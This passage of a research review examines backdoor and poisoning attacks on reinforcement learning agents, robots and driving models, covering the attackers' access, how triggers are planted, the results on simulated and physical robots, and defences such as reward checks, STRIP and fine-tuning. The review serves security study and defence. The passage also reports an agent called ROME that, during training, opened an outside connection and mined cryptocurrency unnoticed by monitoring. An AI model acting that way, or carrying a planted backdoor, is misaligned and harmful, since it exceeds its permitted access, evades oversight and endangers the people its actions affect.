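| Full control of training | Everything, including the finished policy | A company hired to train the agent, or anyone who publishes a trained one |
| Changes during each step | Observations and rewards as they occur, sometimes actions | A training provider, or the supplier of a tampered environment |
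| Changes to stored episodes | Recorded observations, rewards and sometimes actions | An intruder on the training machine, or the publisher of a dataset |
| Supply of a simulator | Observations and the effects of actions, but not rewards | A simulator's developer, or a cloud provider |
| Supply of another agent | Only that agent's own moves | The publisher of a downloadable opponent or teammate |
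| Alteration of a finished model | The policy's parameters, after training | Someone who packages a model or uploads a changed copy |

The last position is hard to rank, because the attacker takes no part in training but can rewrite the whole policy.

### Inside the training run

Most early attacks assume extensive access. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) object in *Fox in the Henhouse* that someone who can read and write a victim's observations, rewards or policy would not need a backdoor. This is true of an intruder who can keep that access, but a hired trainer loses control once the customer has the model, and so could still use a backdoor.

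*TrojDRL* distinguishes two attackers who make changes at each training step. The stronger one is a training provider who can alter observations, actions and rewards but must use the customer's network design and learning algorithm. The weaker one supplies a tampered environment but cannot alter the agent's actions. Here the customer runs the training and can watch for anything odd.

The SleeperNets attacker waits until an episode is over, then edits the record knowing how the episode turned out. When Rathbun and colleagues introduced this attack in 2024, they argued that it needs no more access than changing each step as it happens, because they assumed that both kinds of attacker had already broken into the training machine. Their 2026 simulator paper described it as more invasive, often requiring malware that can reach the machine's memory. The later view seems right, because the supplier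 of an environment can change a step as it happens but cannot reach the episodes that the customer's program has stored. In offline learning, BAFFLE's attacker publishes a dataset and doesn't have to break into anything.

An attacker may not need to tamper with the reinforcement learning stage. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training on clean data can strengthen a weak backdoor in a language-model agent if the hidden behaviour earns extra reward. The backdoor did not strengthen when the earlier data contained too little poison.

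### Supplying the simulator

The Daze attack needs no access to rewards, because the attacker's simulator makes ignoring the trigger costly by replacing the agent's actions with random ones. Suppose the trigger appears at the red light and the target action is "drive on". If the car chooses to drive on, the simulator does not move it. It shows the same light again without the trigger, the car brakes, and its return is the usual 7.1. If the car brakes while the trigger is present, the simulator overrides it and acts at random. With one random step that is equally likely to brake or drive on, the expected return is

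$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 7.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(-17) = -4.95$$

Driving on is better by about 12, even though the user's reward function is unchanged. The car has learned that driving on is harmless when it sees the trigger. That is true only in this simulator, so on a real road the car would enter the junction when it saw the trigger.

The attack's two theorems, on success and stealth, rest on the same reasoning. The best policy always obeys the trigger, so the random actions never affect it and it only has to solve the original task.

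In simulation, Daze did little harm to normal performance. Poisoned agents earned 6% less than clean ones on Half Cheetah and about the same on the other two movement tasks. The adapted fixed-reward attack cut the normal return by more than half on both Half Cheetah and Hopper. But in all three tasks, the trigger was an extra input added only for that purpose. A real robot has no such input, so we can learn little from the high success rates there about how an attacker would activate the backdoor.

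Rathbun and colleagues also built two tasks with realistic depth-camera images. In one, a wheeled Turtlebot2 has to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. In the other, a Fetch robot carries a ball to a table. The target actions were to accelerate and to accelerate while turning. Success rates are in per cent.

| Attack | Intersection: success | Intersection: normal return | Ball delivery: success | Ball delivery: normal return |
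|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 238.4 | – | 441.3 |
| Daze | 92.3 | 226.7 | 93.2 | 392.7 |
| Fixed reward, adapted | 65.5 | 223.8 | 5.4 | 375.4 |
| SleeperNets, adapted | 99.8 | 158.6 | 74.5 | 404.3 |

Daze is the only attack with a high success rate and a fairly high normal return in both tasks. Its lead over SleeperNets in the ball task is uncertain, because SleeperNets' success rate had a standard deviation of 49 points. SleeperNets probably worked almost perfectly in some training runs and failed completely in others.

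The paper lists these results under "real world" environments, but the team measured them in simulation. The evidence from physical robots consists of demonstrations. With the trigger present, the Turtlebot2 accelerated into the intersection and crashed, and the Fetch robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. Speed and steering data from two Turtlebot2 runs show the same change, with the robot driving forward and hardly turning. This is good evidence that a backdoor can carry over from a simulator to a real robot, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. Rathbun and colleagues believe they are the first to show such a transfer in reinforcement learning.

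The attack also depends more on the task than the theorems suggest. A simulator's developer can plant a response without knowing what the user will train, but that response does damage only in some tasks. For example, accelerating is dangerous at an intersection but may be harmless on an empty test track. Rathbun and colleagues designed both tasks, so they could choose target actions that would cause a crash.

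### Supplying an opponent

Developers of game-playing agents often download trained agents for their own agents to practise against. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the downloaded agent is malicious, but it sees only what any player would see and makes only legal moves.

Most of the time the malicious agent plays to win. Occasionally it makes a short series of moves as the trigger. If the victim responds with the actions the attacker wants, the malicious agent starts losing on purpose. The victim then scores more points, so its learning algorithm reinforces those actions.

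TrojDRL and SleeperNets make the target action look best to an online learner by changing the immediate reward, and Daze does so by disrupting whatever follows the other actions. The malicious opponent uses a third method, giving points away after the target action to improve what follows it.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (ICML 2026) reports in its summary that corrupting 3% of the training data is enough for a success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in the victim's performance. These are the attack's best results, which vary widely. The table shows agents trained with PPO at the 3% setting. All of them see the ten most recent frames, and those with memory also have a recurrent network. The last three columns give the victim's average score when the opponent uses 0%, 10% or 30% of its steps for the trigger.

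| Game | Memory | Trigger success | Score, no trigger | Score, 10% | Score, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | No | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | Yes | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | No | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | Yes | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | No | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | Yes | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

Only one of these agents responded to more than 90% of triggers. The score fell by more than 80% in two cases, both when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger. With triggers on 10% of steps, the largest fall was 50%. Agents with memory were more vulnerable in every game. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because these agents are better at connecting a response with points that arrive later.

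Even the largest drops in score did not make the victim lose on average. Scores in these games are the victim's points minus the opponent's, so a score of 0.7 in Surround means the victim still finished slightly ahead. Liu and colleagues also tested the signal on a clean agent, a control that Wang and colleagues' earlier attack on two-player games lacked. In Pong, the clean agent scored 18.9 without the signal and 19.4 when the opponent gave it on 30% of steps, so the signal itself doesn't confuse an ordinary agent.

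The attack is not always well hidden. In Pong without memory, the victim scored 18.9 after clean training but 15.3 at the 3% setting. At 1%, it scored 18.8, and the trigger worked about as often as at 3%. The 3% figure seems to describe how often the malicious agent starts a signal. If so, it leaves out the later steps on which that agent deliberately loses, and more than 3% of the victim's experience is affected.

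A comparison in the game Boxing suggests that extra access helped the attacker only slightly. Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 93.6% for Wang and colleagues' method, which builds the victim's policy directly. Liu and colleagues' attack performed best on this combination of game, algorithm and network, so the gap could be much wider elsewhere.

The malicious agent also needs more than an ordinary policy network, because it has to infer what the victim did, track its own score and switch between behaviours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires additional program code, which a careful user could find. The attack only applies to agents that train with others, so a robot that learns alone in a simulator is not exposed to it.

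### Changing the software or the finished model

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with a software component used in training or by altering a finished model. Contributors to shared libraries could do this, as could anyone able to upload a changed copy of a popular model under a similar name. The TrojanTO attack, which modifies a trained sequence model, requires the same kind of access.

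### Triggers that belong in the scene

In many experiments, researchers present the trigger by editing the agent's input. To do this in practice, an attacker would have to alter the sensor's output before it reaches the policy, while the system is in use, which may be harder than poisoning the training data.

*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) proposed triggers that are "in-distribution", meaning that the normal environment can produce them. One example is a particular arrangement of ordinary objects. The attacker can arrange the objects or wait for the pattern to appear, without tampering with the agent's inputs.

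Their main test was a small grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. A certain arrangement of lava squares triggered the hidden objective, which was to walk into the lava. The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 with it. In a second test, they trained one member of a team of four pursuers to stop just short of a capture.

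A natural trigger also has to be rare, or the owner will see the backdoor during testing. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) used the colours of wall squares as the trigger in a memory task. Three squares with six possible colours each give 216 patterns, so if the colours are random, a tester who runs 1,000 episodes would see the trigger pattern about five times. Nine squares give about ten million patterns, and the tester would almost certainly not see the trigger in that many episodes.

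They tested four tasks, three of which had natural triggers, and assumed the attacker had full control of training. The table shows the percentage of trained agents that reached a 95% success rate, either at the normal task or at the hidden behaviour.

| Task | Trigger | Clean agents, normal task | Backdoored agents, hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, one line | Artificial change to the input | 92.2 | 53.8 |
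| Lava, scattered | Arrangement of lava | 100 | 13.4 |
| Memory | Wall colours | 50.0 | 67.2 |
| Wheeled robot in simulation | Positions of nearby obstacles | 100 | 99.6 |

The results vary too much to show that natural triggers are generally harder to plant. Natural triggers produced both the best and the worst results, and the tasks differ in many other ways. The security implications of the 13.4% figure depend on the attacker's access. Someone who controls training can make about eight attempts and keep the one that works, but a data supplier usually gets one attempt and cannot check the result.

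Natural triggers can also activate the backdoor by accident. In the memory task, agents often showed the hidden behaviour when the wall colours only resembled the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced the problem with extra training, which again requires control over training.

The wheeled robot gives the clearest result. It was supposed to drive to a green circle and avoid a red one. Backdoored robots reached the green circle in 98% of normal episodes and the red one in 98% of triggered episodes. Clean robots went to the red circle in only 3 to 4% of triggered episodes. But to trigger the backdoor, the researchers kept two obstacles in fixed positions relative to the moving robot. Obstacles could be in those positions by chance at any one moment, but they are very unlikely to stay there for a whole episode. An attacker on a real street would have to move two objects alongside the robot,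 which is conspicuous and takes some skill.

Ordinary objects have worked as triggers on real robot arms. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes arms that sort parts or pack them in boxes, but drop an item when a certain common workspace object is present. To trigger the drop, the attacker needed only to leave that object on the table. The attack succeeded in up to 10 of 10 trials, though this is the best result and the number of trials was small.

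### When the attacker can reach only one sensor

Many robots combine several sensors, and an attacker may be able to influence only one of them. An attacker can place a printed sign in view of a car's camera, but that does not let them choose what the car's laser scanner measures, so the same sign can appear alongside very different scanner readings.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, first released in January 2026, tested this on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, and the target behaviours were turning left or right, driving straight on and stopping. The researchers trained the policies in simulation and ran them on the real robot. For two learning algorithms, the table shows the percentage of normal trials in which the robot reached the goal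 and the percentage of triggered trials in which it did what the attacker wanted.

| Attack | PPO: goal reached | PPO: attack success | TRPO: goal reached | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | – | 93.4 | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6 | 34.5 | 82.5 | 43.9 |
| BadRL | 87.3 | 57.0 | 88.2 | 46.5 |
| SleeperNets | 88.7 | 21.3 | 87.9 | 11.9 |
| New attack | 89.1 | 83.5 | 90.7 | 76.3 |

All three older attacks did much worse here than in the games where other teams reported success rates near 100%. SleeperNets, which has the strongest theoretical guarantees of the three, did worst. The new attack trains the policy to respond to a range of trigger appearances. Using one fixed pattern instead cut its success rate from 83.5% to 43.4%.

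The team attributes the older attacks' failures to the sensor readings that the attacker cannot control. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate this cause from others. Differences between the real and simulated cameras could also matter, since the new attack's success rate fell to 56.7% when its training left out simulated changes in lighting, scale and viewpoint. Another possible cause is the robot's continuous actions, which adapted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets had already struggled with in simulation. To isolate the effect of those readings, the team would have to repeat the test with a robot that has only a camera.

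The new attack also needs more access than the paper's threat model allows. Under that threat model, the attacker can add triggers to a small share of the training data but cannot change the rewards. But in the method, the attacker also adds a separate training objective that pushes the policy directly towards the target behaviour, which someone who only supplied data could not do. The result therefore shows what an attacker who controls training can do with one sensor at the time of use, which is still useful to know when training is outsourced.

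Triggers that a robot feels rather than sees face similar difficulties. *StepTrigger* (2026) describes a backdoor in a legged robot that is activated by a patch of ground under the robot's feet. The attack has been tested only in simulation, where the trigger was sensitive to the patch's shape. A physical robot's feet would add noise, delays and uneven contact.

### Has anyone attacked a real system this way?

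None of the papers on attackers' access discussed here documents a malicious backdoor in a deployed reinforcement learning agent or robot. Every success rate comes from researchers attacking their own systems. However, these papers did not set out to search incident records, so attacks may have happened that they do not mention. A backdoor might also go unrecognised, since the owner of a robot that crashed once could blame a faulty sensor.

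The real cases that researchers cite concern other kinds of attack. Vyas and colleagues point to general software compromises, including a malicious package that reached users of test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. These cases show that attackers can get into the software agents depend on, but not that anyone has used that access to change what an agent learns.

Lai and colleagues mention two real training failures that involved no attacker. During reinforcement learning, an Alibaba agent called ROME opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. The cloud provider's firewall detected this, but monitoring of the training run did not. In the other case, a reward signal gave an OpenAI model an odd habit that went unnoticed until after release. Developers can evidently overlook strange behaviour that nobody tried to hide,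 so they might also overlook a backdoor that an attacker designed to be hidden.

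## What has been shown for autonomous driving?

Researchers have used backdoors to make simulated cars crash, cause traffic jams and fail to reach their destinations. The experiments did not involve production vehicles. None of the backdoors took a car to a place the attacker had chosen, so the diversions to a hospital or a secluded street are still hypothetical.

The studies also differ in whether they used closed-loop or open-loop tests. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what it observes next, as on a real road. In an open-loop test, researchers feed recorded scenes to a model and score its output. The output doesn't change the recording, so an open-loop test can reveal a dangerous choice but not whether the car would have crashed.

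### A car that smooths traffic

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, attacked a self-driving car trained by reinforcement learning to prevent traffic jams. They simulated 21 vehicles on a single-lane ring 230 metres long. An earlier experiment with real cars on a circular track had shown that jams can form without any accident or obstacle. The drivers started evenly spaced and tried to hold the same speed, but small differences grew into stop-and-go waves. The simulated human drivers produced the same waves, which the single self-driving car then removed in about 50 seconds. Traffic settled at roughly 3.8 metres per second (14 km/h).

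The car's reward at each step depended on every vehicle on the ring:

$$r_t = \Big[1 - \frac{A_t}{v_{\text{des}}}\Big]^+ + \Big[1 - \frac{B_t}{b_{\max}}\Big]^+$$

Here $A_t$ is the typical gap (the root mean square) between the vehicles' speeds and the desired speed $v_{\text{des}}$. $B_t$ is the typical change in speed since the previous step, and $b_{\max}$ is the largest possible change. The plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. The reward reaches its maximum of 2 when all vehicles hold the desired speed, and a jam anywhere on the ring lowers it.

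One car can start a jam because human drivers react late. Suppose a car slows from 4 to 3 metres per second. The driver behind takes a moment to react, and by then the gap has shrunk. To restore it, this driver has to go slower than 3 metres per second for a while, so the next driver faces a larger drop in speed. If each drop is $g$ times as large as the one ahead, the drop $n$ cars back is

$$d_n = g^n d_0$$

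For example, if $g$ were 1.1, an initial drop in speed of 1 metre per second would grow to 4.2 metres per second 15 cars back, and that car would have to stop. If $g$ is below 1, the disturbance dies out. The cause is hard to trace because the wave travels backwards, away from the car that caused it.

In the attack, a malicious driver is directly in front of the self-driving car. The trigger is a particular combination of the two cars' speeds and the distance between them, which the attacker produces by driving, without touching the victim's sensors.

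Wang and colleagues tested two outcomes. In the congestion attack, the backdoored car braked sharply and accelerated again a few seconds later. Stop-and-go waves returned about 25 seconds after the braking, and some vehicles came to a standstill. A clean controller in the same situation accelerated gently, and no jam formed. The evidence for this attack comes from one example run on the single-lane ring.

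The other attack, which Wang and colleagues call an insurance attack, caused a rear-end collision. In many countries the driver behind is at fault in such a collision, so the attacker could claim compensation. When the malicious driver slowed down, the backdoored car accelerated and hit the car in front about a second later, while the clean controller braked and avoided the collision. The attack caused a crash in all 20 runs, each with different random starting conditions. It also worked in an example on a two-lane ring, where the crash blocked one lane and set off stop-and-go waves in the other. The cars in these experiments were travelling at little more than cycling speed.

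When nobody activated the trigger, the backdoored controller lost at most 1% of its reward. In one comparison, it averaged 468.2 and the clean controller 469.2, a difference of 0.2%. That comparison covers three 400-second runs. Because the trigger consists of ordinary speeds and distances, human drivers might produce it by chance, and 20 minutes of driving is too short to tell how often that would happen.

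The attacker in this study has a lot of access. They retrain a finished controller on its normal decisions mixed with about 1% poisoned ones, then hand it to the user. Because the retraining data pair observations with actions, the attacker doesn't have to make the bad action rewarding, which TrojDRL and SleeperNets must do.

Wang and colleagues also tried two methods that use the network's internal responses to find poisoned samples. Spectral signatures looks for samples that stand out along the direction in which the responses vary most. Activation clustering splits the responses into two groups and checks how well the split fits, since a clean separation suggests that some of the data are poisoned. Neither method separated the poisoned samples from the genuine ones. The clustering score was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the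 best existing defences do not suit this kind of attack, but two methods are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### Merging on a highway

Two papers by Rathbun and colleagues use Highway Merge, a simple driving task in which a car should move left to make room for a vehicle entering the highway. The target action is to merge right, which can cause a collision. Attackers could set rewards to any value in the 2024 SleeperNets paper, but in the 2025 paper on inception attacks, rewards had to stay within the range the attacker had already observed. Both papers also include Safety Car, in which a small simulated robot car drives to a goal using distance sensors. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with the poisoning rate in the column headings.

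| Attack | Highway Merge, any reward (0.5%) | Highway Merge, rewards in range (10%) | Safety Car, any reward (0.5%) | Safety Car, rewards in range (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Incept | – | 61.6 | – | 100 |
| SleeperNets | 100 | 1.5 | 100 | 87.0 |
| TrojDRL | 57.2 | 1.2 | 86.7 | 54.0 |
| BadRL | 0.2 | – | 70.6 | – |

On Highway Merge, SleeperNets succeeded completely in the earlier test but failed almost completely in the later one, even though the attacker poisoned 20 times as much data. TrojDRL did only slightly better with less poison, reaching a 3.3% success rate at a poisoning rate of 7.5%. Its figures are less comparable because the two papers used somewhat different versions of TrojDRL.

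Even without a limit on rewards, the task was difficult to attack. SleeperNets' 100% success rate came from a version with very large altered rewards. Six versions with smaller altered rewards had success rates between 28.5% and 99.3%. TrojDRL's average success rate of 57.2% had a standard deviation of 29 points, and its backdoor lowered the normal return by about 9%.

Rathbun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the task's design. All its rewards are positive, so an attacker who keeps the poisoned rewards within the task's normal range cannot penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger. A crash ends the episode, so an agent that merges into another car loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Agents also learn this task very quickly.

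The first two features give the attacker the same problem as the earlier two-action example, where no permitted reward could make up for the later rewards the agent lost. Q-Incept's relabelling avoids that loss, which explains why it did so much better than the other two. But its success rate varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that developers might use task design to weaken backdoors. This is plausible, but they did not vary the task's features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Task design would also protect less against target actions that do no immediate harm in training, such as braking on an empty road. A car that merges into traffic on 62% of triggers is still very dangerous.

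The contrasting result in Safety Car supports the explanation. The limit on rewards made much less difference there, and SleeperNets still reached 87%. Rathbun and colleagues think this may be because the robot accelerates weakly, so one wrong action changes little.

In the 2024 paper, Rathbun and colleagues measured attack success by adding the trigger to every observation in an ordinary episode and calculating how likely the agent was to choose the target action. The car did not have to carry out that choice, and none of these percentages is a crash rate. A success rate of 100% on Highway Merge therefore means that the agent would always try to merge right, including when the lane is empty.

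### Complete driving policies

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoored driving agents on whole routes in the MetaDrive simulator. The agents had learned from recorded drives and controlled both steering and throttle. They had to reach a destination without crashing, on maps of three difficulty levels, the hardest of which included crossroads and roundabouts.

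The trigger was a coordinated manoeuvre by two other cars, such as both passing the victim at once. It made the victim turn left or brake suddenly. The table shows the percentage of trips that failed when the target action was a left turn, first without the trigger and then with it. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and averaged each figure over 100 trips.

| Learning algorithm | Easy maps | Medium maps | Hard maps |
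|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 0 / 100 | 15 / 100 | 33 / 100 |
| BCQ | 0 / 69 | 28 / 83 | 37 / 78 |
| Behaviour cloning | 33 / 90 | 45 / 71 | 35 / 31 |

The backdoor worked on every map with the two algorithms that use rewards. With behaviour cloning on hard maps, the agent failed about a third of its trips with or without the trigger, and the trigger reduced its reward only from 219 to 193. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as successful on all three algorithms, which overstates the result for behaviour cloning on hard maps.

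More complicated manoeuvres were harder to plant as triggers. When one car braked while another overtook, COptiDICE agents failed 56% of their trips on hard maps, compared with 21% without the trigger. The paper swaps the medium and hard labels on some results between tables, so the differences between those two levels are unreliable.

Other cars' unusual driving could also make a clean agent fail, and the main results do not include a clean agent facing the same manoeuvres. A separate test partly addresses this. At first, the backdoored agents also reacted to manoeuvres that merely resembled the trigger, and failed on 78 to 100% of those trips. After Chen and colleagues added counterexamples to the training data, the failure rate was 13% or less, so similar traffic did not usually cause failures by itself.

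Chen and colleagues also tried smoothing the recorded trajectories before training. Smoothing cut failures from 100% to 21–31% when the target action was braking, but did not reduce them when the target action was a left turn.

The paper describes its attack as one on end-to-end driving, which it defines as going directly from raw sensor data to steering and throttle. But the simulator gave the agents ready-made features, including the car's speed, its heading and information about its surroundings. The experiment therefore tests decisions in traffic, but not the recognition of other cars in camera images or laser scans.

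The attack also requires more access than it first appears to. The attacker works for an outside company that annotates driving data. Annotators normally label what is already in a recording, but this attack adds new drives and changes the recorded actions and rewards.

### Models that predict or describe the road

Some driving systems divide the work between several models. One may predict how the scene will develop, and another may plan a path based on that prediction. An attacker can poison only the prediction model.

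*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned the training clips of a video world model, which predicts the next camera frames from the previous ones. The model learned to predict that a particular kind of delivery rider coming towards the car would disappear. The planner learned only from correct driving, but it relied on the world model's internal representation of the future. When that representation showed a clear road, the planner kept going.

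The table gives the percentage of triggered clips in which each failure occurred.

| Failure | Clean model | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rider disappeared from all predicted frames | 18.8 | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| The planned path continued although the car should have yielded | 17.5 | 83.8 | 90.3 |
| Both | 12.5 | 70.0 | 86.2 |

The last row is the most informative because it counts only cases in which the false prediction and the dangerous plan occurred together. Without the trigger, the poisoned system planned slightly more accurately than the clean one, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the poisoning. When the rider appeared in only some of the observed frames, the joint failure rate fell to 64.8%.

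The backdoor also responded to similar objects. A rider in different clothes caused the joint failure in 24.6% of clips, and a bicycle of the same colour as the trigger in 31.4%. Shuai and colleagues take these lower rates as evidence that the backdoor is specific to its trigger. It is fairly specific, but the rates are about 2 and 2.5 times the clean model's 12.5% for the original rider. A developer who tested many kinds of cyclists might therefore notice that something was wrong.

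Shuai and colleagues tested the planner open-loop, on recorded clips from a front camera, and did not measure collisions. In a moving car, the model would make new predictions from new images as the rider came closer. The rider might reappear in a prediction early enough for the car to brake, or the model might keep removing the rider until the collision. Shuai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one system and one trigger, and that their results may not extend to cars with several sensors or to closed-loop planners.

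Earlier attacks targeted other components. Chen and colleagues describe backdoors that made a lane detector misplace the lane when a fixed pattern was in view, and one that made a model mispredict another car's path when that car drove in a particular way. Both kinds of attack directly cause a wrong estimate, and the effect on the attacked car depends on how the rest of its system uses that estimate.

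Language models add another step between the backdoor and the steering. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) considers a third party that supplies a car with a backdoored vision-language model. When a certain object comes into view, the model gives a dangerous instruction in words, such as to accelerate. The paper illustrates the threat with a car that would speed up when it encounters a football and hit the children playing with it.

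Later studies of such models include *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The 2026 attack targets two versions of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes. The researchers count an attack as successful if the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and they also measure false alarms and the quality of normal answers. Because the questions concern recorded scenes, a high success rate would show only that the attacker can control the model's text. Another program would still have to turn that text into a dangerous movement.

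### A diversion without a backdoor

The best evidence that an attacker can redirect a car comes from a different kind of attack. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a malicious car with a screen on its back, driving ahead of the victim. The images on the screen influence the victim's steering, and the attacker changes them according to how the victim responds. In the CARLA simulator, the victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes.

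Nobody had tampered with the victim's training, so this is an evasion attack and gives little evidence of how well a backdoor would achieve the same result. It does show that a simulated driving system can go to the wrong place while still driving normally. The attacker had to stay in front of the victim and keep redirecting it, because the victim kept replanning its route. An attacker who relied on a few triggered actions would face the same problem, since the victim could replan and recover after them.

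### How close are these tests to a real car?

The studies with the most realistic images did not let the car drive, and the closed-loop studies did not use realistic images.

| Study | Part with the backdoor | Closed loop? | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Controller for speed and lane changes | Yes | A crash or a traffic wave |
| Rathbun and colleagues, Highway Merge | Driving policy | No | Choosing to merge right |
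| Chen and colleagues | Driving policy | Yes | Failing to complete the trip |
| Shuai and colleagues | Video prediction | No | Rider removed and car continuing |
| *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* | Answers to questions | No | The attacker's chosen output |

The physical backdoor test closest to real driving used the small wheeled robot that accelerated into an intersection, but this is still very different from testing a car in traffic.

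Sensors are one important difference between these experiments and real driving. Wang and colleagues' controller received speeds and distances directly from the simulator, but a real car has to estimate them. Errors in those estimates could hide a trigger that depends on a narrow range of values, or activate the backdoor by accident. Many vehicles also combine several cameras with radar or laser scanners. Shuai and colleagues used a dataset with images from six cameras but changed and tested only the front view. Another sensor might still detect the rider that the video model had removed, but this would help only if the planner used that sensor's data.

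Deployed vehicles can also have safety systems that are independent of the learned policy. An emergency brake that measures the distance to the car ahead could counter the acceleration in the insurance attack. It would help less against the congestion attack, because the car only brakes and speeds up again, which is unlikely to trigger a system designed to prevent collisions. The experiments do not measure either effect. The high failure rates come from cars in which nothing overrode the backdoored model, so they may overstate the danger to a car with good independent protection.

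The last difference is who controls the training data. A company that records its own drives and trains its own models gives outsiders fewer opportunities than these studies assume, but it may still depend on outside data, labelling or models. Chen and colleagues point out that Scale AI, an outside company, is credited with labelling the public driving datasets nuScenes and PandaSet, and that BDD100K used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Shuai and colleagues add that developers often adapt video models from outside recordings or published checkpoints. An attacker could therefore compromise some driving models through a supplier, but would have to get the poisoned data past the company's own checks, which none of these experiments reproduced.

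## Can a backdoor be found or removed?

Defenders can find or suppress many of the backdoors that researchers have planted in game-playing agents. But most methods need clean data for comparison, and the main exception needs a simulator the defender can trust. Some defences check data and rewards before or during training. Others examine or retrain the finished model, or monitor the agent while it runs.

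### Before and during training

The simplest precautions deny attackers the access they need. Keeping outsiders off the training machine stops them from editing stored episodes, which SleeperNets and Q-Incept depend on. But isolation doesn't help if the developer brings in a poisoned dataset, simulator or opponent. Checking where these came from is useful, but a valid digital signature only shows that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it, and the publisher could be the attacker. None of the defence studies described here measured how many attacks these precautions would stop.

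A developer can also check the rewards. Rathbun and colleagues describe a simple detector that flags a reward $r_t$ if it lies outside the range of the normal reward function $R$:

$$r_t < \inf R \quad\text{or}\quad r_t > \sup R$$

Here $\inf R$ and $\sup R$ are the lower and upper limits of the normal rewards, so the detector never flags an unpoisoned reward. In the game Q\*bert, normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, but unrestricted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5, so the detector catches both attacks there.

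However, the check would miss TrojDRL's original rewards of 1 and −1 in any game whose normal rewards cover that range. It would also miss Q-Incept, which keeps its rewards within the range by design, and Daze, which does not change the reward function. The developer also has to take the limits from the task definition, because limits estimated from poisoned data could already include the attacker's rewards.

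### Looking for traces in the finished model

Several defences for image classifiers look for traces that poisoned samples leave inside the network. Suppose an attacker has labelled some stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network learns to give them the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, so its internal activations may differ. Activation clustering and spectral analysis, the two methods that failed in the *Stop-and-Go* tests, look for such differences among samples with the same label. Spectral analysis does this by giving each sample $i$ a score,

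$$\big(v^\top(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the sample's activations, $\bar h$ is their average for that label, and $v$ is the direction in which they vary most. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores. Pruning changes the network itself, by removing weights or neurons that seem to matter little for normal inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them.

Dai and colleagues tried all three methods against TrojanTO, along with fine-tuning and a method that filters observations. Fine-tuning worked best, and the other four were largely ineffective.

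Clustering and spectral analysis probably performed poorly because a robot's action is a list of continuous numbers, which provides no labels for grouping the samples. Both methods also need the poisoned samples, but in a TrojanTO attack the developer's training data contain none, because the attacker changes the model after training.

Other classifier defences try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small change to the input that makes a classifier give the same answer for every image. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, point out that this kind of search works poorly when the trigger makes an agent act at random. They also note that many classifier defences need correct examples, which reinforcement learning usually can't provide. A search that examines one observation at a time can also miss a trigger made up of several moves.

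Some defenses designed for classifiers also work on agents. In *BehaviorGuard*'s experiments, a trigger cut an agent's score in Breakout from 445 to 33. STRIP, which blends an input with others and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant, brought the score back to 445. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, which try to reconstruct the trigger, did not help, with scores of 23 and 31. STRIP was less suitable for a team of agents, where it lowered the normal win rate from 99% to 87%.

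### Retraining the agent

A defender can try to remove a backdoor without first finding it by fine-tuning the agent, which means continuing its training on clean data. This may not work because the trigger never appears in clean data, so nothing directly teaches the agent to respond differently to it.

Retraining removes some backdoors better than others. *BehaviorGuard* retrained agents in the normal environment and measured their scores with the trigger present. In Space Invaders, the score rose from 114 to 752, slightly above the normal score of 722. In Breakout, it rose only to 309. In Pong, it rose only from 2.1 to 3.0, and retraining lowered the agent's normal score from 16.9 to 7.1. In three two-player games with BACKDOORL backdoors, retraining recovered between 31% and 70% of the lost win rate. Results also varied across studies of language-model agents.

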